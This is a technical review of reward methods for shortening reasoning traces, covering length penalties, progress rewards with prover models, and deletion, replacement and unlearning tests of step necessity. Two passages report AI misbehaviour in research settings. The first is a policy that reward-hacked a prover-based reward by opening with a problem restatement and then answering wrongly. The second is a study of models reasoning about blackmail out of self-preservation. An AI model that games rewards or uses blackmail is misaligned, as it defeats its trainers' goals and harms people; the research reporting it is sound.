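The two short traces receive the same reward when they reach the right answer, although one keeps the multiplication and the other keeps the restatement. Only the outcome reward separates them, because the trace without S3 fails more often. At α = 0.15, its higher failure rate is enough to give the full trace a higher average reward. At α = 0.4, the trace without S3 has the higher average reward of the two, so a model that hasn't discovered the trace with S2 and S3 gains by skipping the multiplication. A reward that measured each step's contribution could separate S1 from S3 directly.

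Arora and Zanette tested the reward on two small models trained to reason by imitating R1's outputs. Training with the reward took only 100 reinforcement learning steps on 3,200 problems. The table gives the 7B model's accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Penalty | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6% (1,626) | 93.3% (4,044) | 55.7% (13,173) |
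| α = 0 | 93.6% (1,346) | 92.7% (3,340) | 53.7% (11,725) |
| α = 0.05 | 92.7% (943) | 92.3% (3,259) | 56.0% (10,768) |
| α = 0.1 | 91.7% (813) | 92.1% (2,824) | 51.3% (10,893) |
| α = 0.2 | 88.9% (249) | 88.3% (1,978) | 53.3% (9,209) |
| α = 0.4 | 82.3% (106) | 83.3% (1,719) | 51.3% (9,832) |

With α = 0.1, the model used 30 per cent fewer tokens on MATH500 than before training, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 points. But training with α = 0, which gave the model no incentive to be brief, produced more than half of that reduction in tokens, so outcome rewards don't always lengthen responses. Arora and Zanette suggest that these models' responses got shorter because the models had never been through reinforcement learning before, or because the training problems were too easy.

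GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can make the choice of α irrelevant. Suppose every response to a question is right and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest response gets an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, for any α above zero. A small α then penalizes length as strongly as a large one. When Arora and Zanette included the division, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply. Their main experiments left it out, as Dr. GRPO does.

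### When shorter traces cost accuracy

A common worry is that length penalties do the most harm on hard problems, where models need long traces. A truncation test by Arora and Zanette supports this worry. When they stopped the original 7B model at 8,000 tokens and counted unfinished responses as wrong, accuracy fell by 14.7 points on AIME, 4.7 on MATH500 and 0.3 on GSM8K.

Their trained models, by contrast, lost more accuracy on the easier benchmarks. Compared with α = 0, the strongest penalty (α = 0.4) lowered accuracy by 11.3 points on GSM8K, 9.4 on MATH500 and 2.4 on AIME, which is less than one of AIME's 30 problems. The reward probably explains this. When all eight responses to an easy question are right, only length distinguishes their rewards. When just one response to a hard question is right, its reward is at least 0.6 higher than the others' even at α = 0.4, so the model still learns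 mostly from the answer. Arora and Zanette add that length fell so quickly at α = 0.4 that the model probably couldn't adapt.

In theory, whether a length penalty lowers accuracy depends on what one assumes about short answers. Arora and Zanette prove that their penalty doesn't lower accuracy if every question has a right response and the model can learn to give any response with any probability. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) instead treats accuracy as a function of length, Acc(L), and subtracts a fixed penalty λ for each token. The best length is then the point where one more token adds exactly λ to accuracy. Accuracy is still rising there, so any fixed penalty lowers it somewhat. The second assumption seems more realistic for hard problems, where a model can't simply learn to produce a short, reliable solution.

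Several methods therefore vary the penalty. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) penalizes extra tokens more on questions the model usually solves than on those it rarely solves. This halved the average token use of a 1.5B model without a significant loss of accuracy. On the hardest problems, it was more accurate than a uniform penalty, which is fairly direct evidence that a uniform penalty can do harm there. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) adjusts the penalty during training, raising it while accuracy is high and lowering it when accuracy drops. Light-R1 limits the reward for shortening to avoid what *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls "length collapse" early in training.

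Chen and colleagues shortened QwQ's responses by training it to prefer those that stopped after the first right solution. This cut its tokens on MATH500 from 2,408 to 1,016 and its accuracy from 93.0 to 91.0 per cent. When the preferred responses also included a second right solution, often a check of the first, the model scored 92.8 per cent with 1,331 tokens. On AIME 2024, the two-solution version used 46 per cent fewer tokens than the original model and solved one problem fewer. The results suggest that a second solution has some value on harder problems, although the 1.8-point difference between the two versions on MATH500 is only nine problems.

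Some developers penalise particular words instead of length. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose reward for a right answer shrank with each "wait", "hmm" or similar marker. Late in training, its mathematics responses contained an average of 0.6 such words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. Part of this difference came from shorter responses, since the rate per thousand characters differed less sharply, at 0.21 compared with 0.75. These counts can't show whether the model checked its work less or just used fewer of these words when checking.

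## Scoring a step by the progress it makes

Progress, the change that a step produces in the success rate of rollouts, was the first practical proxy for necessity. Used as a reward, it gives the five steps in the pens trace 0, 0.20, 0.18, 0 and −0.01. It therefore rewards S2 for its division, which Clip, Delta and the other repairs to summed scores don't do.

If P(k) is the chance of success after step k, the progress of a whole trace adds up to

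[P(1) − P(0)] + [P(2) − P(1)] + … + [P(N) − P(N − 1)] = P(N) − P(0)

because the terms in between cancel, as they do in Delta. For the pens trace, this is 0.97 − 0.60 = 0.37. Ten more restatements would leave the chance at 0.60 and the total at 0.37, so padding earns nothing. Splitting doesn't help either, since two halves of S2 would share its 0.20. The total can never exceed 1, however long the trace gets.

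However, scoring steps by progress gives redundant steps like S1 no reward, but it doesn't penalize them, so a designer who wants shorter traces must also penalize length. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) defines a similar measure that includes this penalty: the expected number of tokens remaining before the step, minus the expected number remaining after it, minus the length of the step itself. Suppose the model has 100 tokens to go on average. A 20-token restatement that leaves 100 to go earns −20, and a 20-token division that leaves 60 earns +20.

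### The value of a state and the advantage of a step

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) make the main case for using progress as a reward in *Rewarding Progress*. They argue that step rewards should help the model reach the right answer rather than certify that each step is correct, because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it gets there.

A state is the question plus the steps so far, and its value, V, is the policy's chance of success from there. Q is the chance of success after the model adds a particular next step. That step's progress is its advantage, A = Q − V, the change it makes to the chance of success. Process reward models trained on rollout labels usually predict Q, which also reflects the earlier steps.

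This causes trouble in beam search, which samples several next steps for each partial solution and keeps a fixed number of the best results. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20. Suppose the search keeps two partial solutions, whose chances of success start at 0.60 and 0.30. Two continuations of the first reach 0.65 and 0.55, and one continuation of the second reaches 0.50. Ranking by Q keeps both continuations of the first, including the one that lowered the chance of success, and discards the step that raised it the most.

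### Why a different model finishes the trace

The obvious way to measure progress is to let the policy finish its own traces. Setlur and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning this adds nothing to an outcome reward. On average, outcome training already weights each step by Q, which equals V + A. V is the same for every next step the model could write at that point, so it cancels out like any other baseline, and A remains. Adding α times A as a step reward changes the weight to (1 + α) × A. The update points in the same direction as before and is merely larger. (This holds for the average update. Better estimates of A can still make individual updates less noisy.)

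They therefore let a second policy, the prover, finish the trace, and they reward each step with Q under the trained policy plus α times the progress under the prover. The choice of prover matters because the success rate of a very strong or very weak one hardly changes from step to step. A very strong prover solves the problem even after a useless or mistaken step, and a very weak one fails wherever it starts.

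A convenient prover is the policy itself with K attempts. It succeeds if at least one attempt is right. If the policy succeeds with probability Q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K, which a designer can calculate without running a second model. The table applies the formula to S2 and to an invented step on a much harder problem.

| Attempts (K) | Progress of S2 (policy's chance rises from 0.60 to 0.80) | Progress on a hard problem (from 0.02 to 0.05) |
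|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 256 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Four attempts already remove most of S2's measured contribution, while 32 attempts increase that of the step on the hard problem elevenfold. No single value of K suits a training set with both kinds of problem.

Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's Q instead of its progress, using strong provers. The policy learned to begin its responses with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong prover usually succeeds after a restatement, so the restatement received a high reward, although the prover would have succeeded just as often without it. One question asked for the value of x² + y² − z² + 2xy at x = −3, y = 5 and z = −4. The policy restated the question, said it would plug in the values and simplify, and answered −2 instead of −12. One of the four published responses reaches the correct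 answer. Similar behaviour appeared across several training runs.

Subtracting the earlier value matters in practice because training uses only a few samples, and a reward that is always positive reinforces whatever the model happened to write. In theory, the subtraction should make no difference, because the earlier value is the same for every possible next step.

### Which provers help

Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy. The bound grows with the variance of the prover's progress across the steps that the policy might write next, and shrinks when the prover and the policy rank those steps in opposite orders. A good prover, which can be weaker than the policy, should therefore distinguish between the steps without disagreeing too strongly with the policy about which are better.

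These conditions make sense, but the proof in the appendix contains sign errors, and one of them affects the variance term. A direct calculation for a small update gives an improvement proportional to

average of (policy's progress)² + α × average of (policy's progress × prover's progress)

where the averages run over the possible next steps. Suppose there are two equally likely steps, which change the policy's chance of success by +0.01 and −0.01 and the prover's by +0.20 and −0.20. With α = 1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.0020, so the prover makes the update 21 times as effective. If the prover ranked the steps the other way round, the second term would be −0.0020 and the policy would get worse. And if the policy failed equally often after both steps, both terms would be zero, however clearly the prover distinguished them. The prover could then help only over several updates,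 by steering the policy towards states where its own choices start to matter.

A toy experiment supports the idea that provers should be neither too strong nor too weak. A small model had to write ten tokens containing a hidden sequence of five. With a prover of suitable strength, it reached 100 per cent accuracy in 350 training iterations, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective. Provers that were too weak or too strong showed progress close to zero at most steps and didn't help.

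### Results with Gemma 2

The toy experiment used near-exact progress values, with more than 100 rollouts per estimate. For mathematics problems, Setlur and colleagues trained a PRM, which they call a process advantage verifier, to predict progress. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on more than 300,000 partial solutions per policy, typically labelling each with the success rate of 20 completions.

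They first used the verifier to guide beam search with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Accuracy was 8 to 10 per cent higher than when an outcome reward model chose among complete sampled solutions. The search also needed less computation, by a factor of 1.5 to 5 according to the paper's summary and 5 to 10 according to its results. For the 2B model, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. When the three models served as provers for one another, the 27B model did best with the 9B prover, the clearest sign in these experiments that a weaker prover can work better than a stronger one.

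In reinforcement learning, adding progress to the outcome reward raised accuracy by 11 per cent for the 2B model and 15 per cent for the 9B model, relative to their starting points. Both gains were more than 7 per cent larger than with the outcome reward alone, and training was about six times as sample-efficient. The 2B prover worked better for both policies, although both soon outperformed it. The best values of α were 5 and 3, so progress under the prover carried more weight than the outcome term.

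Rewarding progress also kept the policy's responses more varied. Given 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2B policy trained only on outcomes solved fewer problems than the fine-tuned model did before reinforcement learning. The policy trained with progress stayed more than 7 per cent ahead of the outcome-trained one at every number of attempts up to 128. This is probably because the progress reward reinforces useful steps even in responses with wrong answers, so the policy keeps more than one promising way to begin.

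These results are about accuracy. Responses in the reinforcement learning runs had at most 512 tokens, and the paper doesn't report whether they became shorter or less repetitive. It therefore gives good evidence that rewarding progress can speed up learning, but little evidence that doing so removes redundant steps.

### When the model never succeeds

A step reward would be most needed on problems that the policy can't solve at all, because the outcome reward is then always zero. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested several methods in this situation. The model received a list of connections in a star-shaped network and had to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. When the network had ten branches of ten nodes each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found the path.

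Progress measured by the policy itself was useless here because the difference in success rate is zero when no rollout succeeds before or after a step. Prakash and Buvanesh then built provers from two models that solved the task about 65 and 85 per cent of the time. These provers gave non-zero progress at roughly 50 and 60 per cent of steps, but the policy's success rate stayed at zero, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

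They suspect the provers were poorly aligned with the policy. The calculation above suggests a simpler problem, since a policy that fails after every possible step gains nothing from a single update, however the prover scores those steps. The provers may also have been too strong. Each used the best of four attempts, which would raise a 65 per cent success rate to about 98 per cent if the attempts were independent. Some of the non-zero progress may then have been sampling noise.

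This test used one small model on one artificial task, and the researchers had to write their own implementation, which used rollouts instead of a trained verifier. But the same code, like every other method they tried, worked on networks with three branches of three nodes, where the model started at about 20 per cent success. VinePPO, which measures progress with the policy's own rollouts to reduce noise, needed fewer iterations there than Dr. GRPO.

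The model learned the hard task from the outcome reward alone when half of the training problems were easier ones, with five branches of five nodes. The choice of easy problems mattered, because networks with only two branches taught the model to explore two branches and stop, and branches of two nodes taught it to look up the answer directly. A designer whose model never succeeds should probably adjust the training problems before adding a step reward.

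### Progress in long traces

Stopping the reasoning after a step and making the model answer at once takes less compute than finishing a trace of several thousand tokens many times over. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, do this for blocks of text between words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and add each block's progress to the outcome reward. The model that has to answer at once shares its parameters with the policy but behaves differently from a model that can go on thinking, so it can serve as a prover, and the argument that a policy's own progress adds nothing doesn't apply. Accuracy improved over the starting model by two to three times as much as with GRPO, and token efficiency was about 1.5 times as high.

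*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses progress to decide which steps get a length penalty. Its method, SWAP, cuts traces into steps of about 350 tokens, so the model can't create many more steps by adding line breaks. After each step, SWAP measures the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the right answer, which requires no sampling. A step earns reward only if it raises this figure above its previous best, so the model can't earn reward by losing confidence in the right answer and then regaining it.

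The penalty applies when a response is longer than the median correct response to the same question. The total penalty is λ × (length − median) / median, and each step's share is proportional to exp(−gain/τ), so steps with small gains receive most of the penalty. For the pens trace, suppose each step has 20 tokens and the median is 80. With λ = 1, the total penalty is 0.25. The table treats the chances of success as the model's probabilities for the answer 8 and uses τ = 0.1.

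| Step | Gain in log-probability | Share of the penalty | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.00 | 30% | −0.08 |
| S2 | 0.29 | 2% | +0.28 |
| S3 | 0.20 | 4% | +0.19 |
| S4 | 0.00 | 30% | −0.08 |
| S5 | −0.01 | 34% | −0.08 |

This separates S1 from S3, which a penalty on the whole response couldn't do. SWAP then blurs the distinction somewhat, because it normalises the step rewards and adds to each one the rewards of all later steps. Even without the normalisation, S1 would get +0.24, since both gains come after it, and S3 only +0.03, since two penalised steps follow it. SWAP adds these sums to the outcome reward, and only for responses with right answers.

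Li and colleagues tested the parts of the method on a 1.5B model that had learned to reason from R1's outputs. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Outcome reward with a length penalty on the whole response | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Step rewards only | 45.4% | 4,004 |
| Outcome reward and progress, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
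| Outcome reward and progress, penalty spread evenly over steps | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Most of the gain in accuracy appeared without a length penalty. The last two rows are the most relevant to redundancy. Placing the penalty according to progress, rather than evenly, saved a quarter of the tokens at the same accuracy. A stronger penalty applied evenly might have closed part of that gap, but the result suggests that low-progress text is safer to cut than text in general. On a 7B model, SWAP reduced the average length from 8,283 to 4,072 tokens and raised accuracy from 64.2 to 66.8 per cent.

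The method needs careful tuning. The researchers gave the step rewards a weight of 0.3, and accuracy on AIME fell sharply once the weight exceeded about 0.4. Shortening the steps from 350 tokens to 150 lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 86.5 to 83.6 per cent, because very short steps distorted the estimates of their importance.

### Steps that pay off later

Li and colleagues found that most steps made little or no progress, and they take this as a sign of redundancy. But a preparatory step, such as choosing a method or defining a variable, may be essential and still leave the model no closer to stating the answer. Zhou and colleagues object to answer-likelihood signals because a step may contribute only through later deductions.

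Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, ran into the problem in practice. They stop the trace at several points, have the model answer from each, and reward the change in accuracy between points. Reaching a conclusion often takes several steps, so the change was zero at most points. They therefore look a few steps ahead for the next significant change and give the earlier step a discounted share of it. Looking ahead cut the average response on AIME 2024 from 8,638 tokens to 7,065. Accuracy was 29.2 per cent with it and 28.8 per cent without, a difference too small to mean much.

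The repair protects less against padding because the rewards no longer cancel. With a discount of 0.8 per step, S1 would earn 0.16 just for coming before S2, and a second restatement in front of it would earn another 0.13. The method rewards padding that happens to precede a useful step in the same way it rewards preparation. Traces still became much shorter in training, perhaps because the method skips the opening of each trace and requires a minimum distance between cuts, which leaves less room for such padding.

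*Every Step Counts* (2026) addresses a similar difficulty in models that turn questions into database queries, where exploring the database may be necessary but bring no immediate benefit. It passes a discounted share of the final reward back to every step. This rewards exploration, but also any useless step in a successful attempt.

The objection about preparatory steps seems to apply mainly when the model has to answer at once. Most work on long traces uses this method, which takes less compute than letting the model continue. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) compared the two methods on 20 traces from ten hard mathematics problems. When the model had to answer after each sentence, calculations changed the answers most. When it could continue, with 100 rollouts per sentence, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effect. Full rollouts give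 the model time to act on a plan, so the plan's benefit can be measured as soon as the model writes it. The sample is small, and the measure counts any change in the distribution of answers, including changes towards wrong ones.

Full rollouts have the opposite weakness, in that they can give a necessary step almost no credit. If the model would almost always write the division next, its chance of success before S2 already takes the division into account. Writing the division then barely raises that chance, even though the answer depends on it. Progress compares a step with whatever the model would otherwise have written, which may be the same step in other words. A length penalty based on this kind of progress could therefore penalize calculations that are necessary but predictable.

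Progress therefore depends on which model finishes the trace and under what conditions. S2's progress is 0.20 when the policy finishes the trace and 0.02 when a prover has four attempts. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* that labels from sampled completions are sensitive to the model that writes the completions. They keep a training example only if a judging model agrees with the label of every step.

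Their labelling rule also shows how easily a measure of progress can become something close to a measure of correctness. It accepts a step if the success rate afterwards is at least 0.9 times the rate before. For the pens trace, the ratios are 1.00, 1.33, 1.23, 1.00 and 0.99, so all five steps pass. Measuring necessity requires keeping the size of the change, which takes many rollouts to estimate. With eight rollouts before S2 and eight after it, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22, larger than the 0.20 by which S2 raises the success rate.

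## Testing what changes when a step is removed

Scoring steps by progress gives little credit to a necessary step that the model was almost sure to write. A removal test instead compares what happens with and without the step. Because this comparison is counterfactual, its result depends on how the researcher sets up the alternative. Zhang points out that a step's credit changes with the text that replaces it, the model that continues the trace and the method of checking the result. A necessity score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test.

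To test S2 in the pens trace, a researcher could delete the line and leave the rest unchanged, or replace the line with something else and let the model continue from there. A more elaborate option is to change the model's parameters so that it becomes unlikely to write the line.

### Deleting a step and reading off the answer

The simplest test is to delete one step, keep the question and every other step word for word, and have the model answer immediately. If the answer changes, the step counts as necessary. The test takes little compute because the model writes only a short answer for each deletion.

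On the pens trace, this test would probably identify no step as necessary, because later steps still contain the deleted step's result. Deleting S2 leaves "4 × 2 = 8" in S3, and deleting S3 leaves the 8 in S4.

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on four reasoning models. Deleting a step changed the answer in 80 of 8,507 cases (0.9 per cent) on MATH-500 and in 125 of 3,042 cases (4.1 per cent) on the easier GSM8K problems. The highest share for any model was 8.9 per cent, and none of the 698 steps that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for GSM8K was necessary. Zhai and colleagues conclude that more than 90 per cent of steps could each be deleted on its own without changing the answer.

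Another of their experiments suggests that the figures are low partly because the end of a trace is enough to recover the answer, so deleting an earlier step would make little difference. They kept only the last part of 120 correct MATH-500 traces per model. The last 5 per cent of the steps was enough to recover the answer in every trace for QwQ-32B and in at least 96 per cent of traces for DeepSeek-R1.

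Cutting off everything after a chosen step avoids this problem. By that test, one 45-step trace about converting between number bases needed its full length. But truncation only shows where the answer becomes available, not which earlier steps are redundant.

A more sensitive version of deletion measures changes in probability, not just whether the answer changes. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete one step, keep the later text fixed, and measure how much less likely each later step becomes. Their method, AttriCoT, needs only one forward pass per deletion, in which the model reads existing text without writing any. Without S2, the text no longer shows where the 4 in S3 comes from, so S3 should become less likely and S2 should get some credit. However, S2 gets this credit for making the later text more likely, even if that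 text is wrong.

### When two steps do the same work

Suppose the model writes S3 twice and then has to answer at once from whatever steps remain. The chances below are invented.

| Steps left in the trace | Chance of answering 8 |
|---|---|
| S2 and both copies of S3 | 0.98 |
| S2 and either copy of S3 | 0.98 |
| S2 only | 0.40 |

Deleting either copy of the multiplication leaves the chance of success unchanged, so a test that removes one step at a time gives both a score of zero. Deleting both copies lowers the chance of success by 0.58. A designer who penalised every step that scored zero would therefore discourage the model from doing the multiplication at all.

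Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, acknowledge this weakness in their own one-step score. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) calls it "mutual masking" when it affects groups of complete responses that follow the same line of reasoning. A model that never copies a line word for word may still restate or check a result, which is how S4 masks S3 in the pens trace. So it is not safe to delete 90 per cent of the steps together, even though more than 90 per cent may be individually dispensable.

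One remedy is to delete steps one at a time, leaving earlier deletions in place while testing the next step. Once the first copy of S3 is gone, deleting the second lowers the chance by 0.58, so the second copy stays. Chowdhury and Manocha use a greedy version of this. In each round they test the deletion of each remaining step separately, then remove the step whose deletion does the least harm. They stop when any further deletion would change the answer. For a trace of 50 steps, deleting each step once takes 50 tests, the greedy procedure takes up to 1,275, and trying every subset would take about a million billion.

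On six benchmarks, the greedy procedure removed 46 per cent of steps on average, far fewer than the one-at-a-time results would suggest. The two figures come from different models, though, and the traces here had only about ten steps each. The shortened traces kept the model's original answer, right or wrong, in 86 per cent of cases. The procedure accepts only deletions that preserve the answer, so this figure should have been 100 per cent, and its check of the answer was probably noisy or approximate.

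When a solution contains the same step twice, the order of deletion determines which copy the test treats as redundant. For training, it makes more sense to delete steps starting from the end, because if the model repeats a multiplication, the first copy was useful when the model wrote it and only the second was redundant.

Shapley values, a method from 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players, share the credit instead. Imagine adding the steps to an empty trace in every possible order. A step's Shapley value is the average change in the chance of success at the moment it joins. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) applies this to sequences of actions, with the formula

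φ(t) = Σ [|Z|! × (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [f(Z with t) − f(Z)]

where T is the number of steps, Z runs over every set of steps without t, and f is the value of a set, here the chance of success. With S2 already in place, whichever copy of S3 joins first adds 0.58 and the other adds nothing, so each copy gets 0.29. The credits always add up to the total gain.

The sum for one step of a 50-step trace covers 2⁴⁹ sets, so nobody can calculate it in full. *SalaMAnder* (2025), which applies Shapley values to parts of mathematical traces, reduces the computation with a sparse method. Sharing credit also has a drawback for training, because the second copy of S3 gets 0.29 although it added nothing. With ten copies, each would still get 0.058. Padding doesn't raise the total credit, but training on these credits wouldn't discourage any of the copies.

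Tests that remove several steps at once usually delete them rather than replace them. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses deletion because it is simple to apply to many steps in parallel, and describes replacing several steps as problematic.

None of these remedies deals with cases where a later step repeats an earlier step's result. Suppose a researcher works backwards through the original pens trace, removing each step that isn't needed to read off the answer. S5 and S4 can go, but S3 has to stay. S2 can then go too, because "4 × 2 = 8" in S3 already contains the answer. That one remaining line is enough to read off the answer, but the model might not have got it right without the division. Finding out requires a test in which the model redoes the later steps.

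### Replacing a step and letting the model continue

A replacement test keeps only the question and the steps before the tested one. The model then writes the rest again, so none of the original later text, which might contain the missing result, remains. Bogdan and colleagues generate 100 rollouts that keep the original sentence and 100 that start just before it. From the second set, they keep only the rollouts whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original, then compare the answers from the two sets.

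This filter gives credit to necessary steps that the model was likely to write anyway. Suppose that after S1 the model writes the division, S2, in 90 of 100 rollouts and then succeeds 80 per cent of the time. When it writes something else, it succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Its chance of success before S2 is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75, so S2 makes progress of only 0.05. With the filter, S2 gets credit for the difference between 0.80 and 0.30, which is 0.50. But only ten rollouts pass the filter, so the estimate of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.14.

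The model can still restore the removed step by writing something else first and dividing a line later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample whenever the missing content reappears. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts needed to keep its content out. They measure the sentence's effect using only rollouts in which nothing similar appears later.

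Macar and colleagues tried this on a scenario in which models reason about whether to blackmail someone. With the ordinary filter, different types of sentence had fairly similar effects. After they excluded rollouts that restated the removed content, sentences that made a plan had noticeably larger effects than other types, while sentences about self-preservation had almost none. For a calculation, this stricter filter may make a step look more necessary than it is, since a rollout that never divides 12 by 3 in any form has probably gone wrong in other ways too.

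The result also depends on how the replacement is chosen. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences or sentences from other traces, the models' decisions changed little. Replacements sampled from the model at the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. A handwritten replacement can therefore make a step seem unimportant because the model ignores text that doesn't fit.

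Some of the measured difference will also be noise. Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical branches as a control, partly because feeding a text back into a model doesn't exactly restore the state the model was in when it first wrote the text.

### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, turn the replacement test into a procedure for shortening traces. They adapt three definitions from Judea Pearl's work on causality:

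- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that using a given trace would turn a wrong answer into a right one.
- The probability of necessity is the chance that a right answer would have been wrong if an incorrect version had replaced one step and the model had rewritten the rest.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that the original trace gives the right answer and the altered trace gives a wrong one.

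Replacing a step with an incorrect one is different from removing it. If S1 said that pens cost 3 dollars for 2, the model might well get the answer wrong, even though leaving S1 out would do no harm. A planted error tests whether the model will use a step it is given, even if it doesn't need that step. In practice, the experiments mostly avoid this confusion because they prompt the model to continue solving the problem rather than to make a mistake.

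The pruning algorithm starts from a trace that led to the right answer and assumes that the trace was certain to do so. PNS then simplifies to 1 − P, where P is the chance of a right answer after a step is replaced. For each step, a model writes an alternative and continues from it several times. The alternative and its continuation should differ in meaning from the original. A validation model scores the continuations for both coherence and the final answer, and the estimated PNS is 1 minus the average score. The algorithm keeps the steps whose estimated PNS is above a chosen threshold and removes the rest.

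This estimate exaggerates the importance of early steps because it compares a finished trace with a fresh attempt. The replacements in the table are ordinary continuations of the pens trace, and only the final answer counts.

| Step | Chance of success if the model continues without it | PNS | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| S2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| S3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.18 |
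| S4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| S5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

The restatement in S1 gets as much credit as the division and twice as much as the multiplication. If the replacements really avoided the division or the multiplication, S2 and S3 would score higher, but S1 would still score 0.40. On a problem the model solves one time in twenty, a useless opening line would score 0.95. Comparing rollouts with and without the step, as Bogdan and colleagues do, removes this bias.

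The bias may explain why the algorithm pruned so little on hard problems. When Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct wrote and continued the traces, their average length fell from 114 to 27 words on GSM8K and from 282 to 169 on MATH-500, but only from 531 to 523 on AIME. Accuracy rose on all three, including from 82.6 to 87.4 per cent on MATH-500. The algorithm prunes only traces that already led to the right answer, so pruning alone can't explain the rise, and the extra rollouts probably helped.

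Training on the pruned traces is a better test of their value. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three small reasoning models on 1,229 pruned traces and, for comparison, on the same traces before pruning. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with average length in words in brackets.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Unpruned traces | Pruned traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76.4% (1,442) | 81.6% (1,457) | 78.2% (912) |
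| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 84.6% (1,325) | 82.8% (1,445) | 91.7% (1,041) |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 85.8% (1,744) | 59.8% (2,043) | 86.7% (1,031) |

Training on pruned traces led all three models to produce shorter responses. The effect on accuracy is less clear. On the first model, pruning lowered accuracy by 3.4 points compared with the unpruned traces. On the third, most of pruning's apparent advantage comes from the collapse in accuracy to 59.8 per cent after training on unpruned traces. Yu and colleagues list the choice of threshold, the compute needed for rollouts and the quality of the replacements as open problems, and warn that accuracy may fall on very complex tasks.

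### Making the model less able to produce a step

A model can often reconstruct deleted text because the knowledge behind it is still in its parameters. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) therefore changes the parameters. It trains the model to make one step less probable, a process called unlearning, and then has the model answer the original question again without writing out any reasoning. If the answer changes, the model was relying on what the step expressed.

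The test needs controls, since an answer could also change because unlearning damaged the model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning reduced the probability of the target step by 21 to 48 per cent, depending on the dataset. At least 95.7 per cent of the model's answers to other questions in the same dataset stayed the same, and its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. A negative result is harder to interpret, because a model that can reach the answer in several valid ways may still give the same answer after unlearning one.

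Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, adapt this test to the middle of a mathematical trace, where a step's role depends on what came before. For each step, they:

1. give the original model the question and the preceding steps, and make it answer at once, which produces a provisional answer
2. unlearn the step, using five parameter updates that make the model less likely to write it at that point, with an extra term that keeps the model's predictions on other traces close to the original
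3. give the changed model the same question and preceding steps, and measure its confidence in the same provisional answer

Interventional Step Credit (ISC) is the absolute difference between the two models' confidence, measured as the average log-probability per token of the provisional answer.

Neither model sees the tested step or anything after it, so later steps can't reveal its result, and the changed model can't work around the gap by writing more steps. Duplicates should also cause less trouble. When the test reaches the second copy of S3, the model has already seen the first, so the second should get little credit.

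The method assumes that when a model is made to answer early, it computes something like the next step internally. If it can't and guesses instead, unlearning the step may not change the guess. The method could then give some steps low credit because the model needs to write them out.

ISC also measures influence, whether or not the influence is good. Suppose the model's provisional answer after S1 is 8, with a probability of 0.60, and unlearning S2 lowers this to 0.40. For a one-token answer, the credit is |ln 0.60 − ln 0.40| = 0.41. The credit would be the same if the provisional answer were 24 and its probability fell by the same amount, or if unlearning raised the probability from 0.40 to 0.60. A high score therefore means that the step affects what the model expects to answer, not that the step is correct or makes the right answer more likely.

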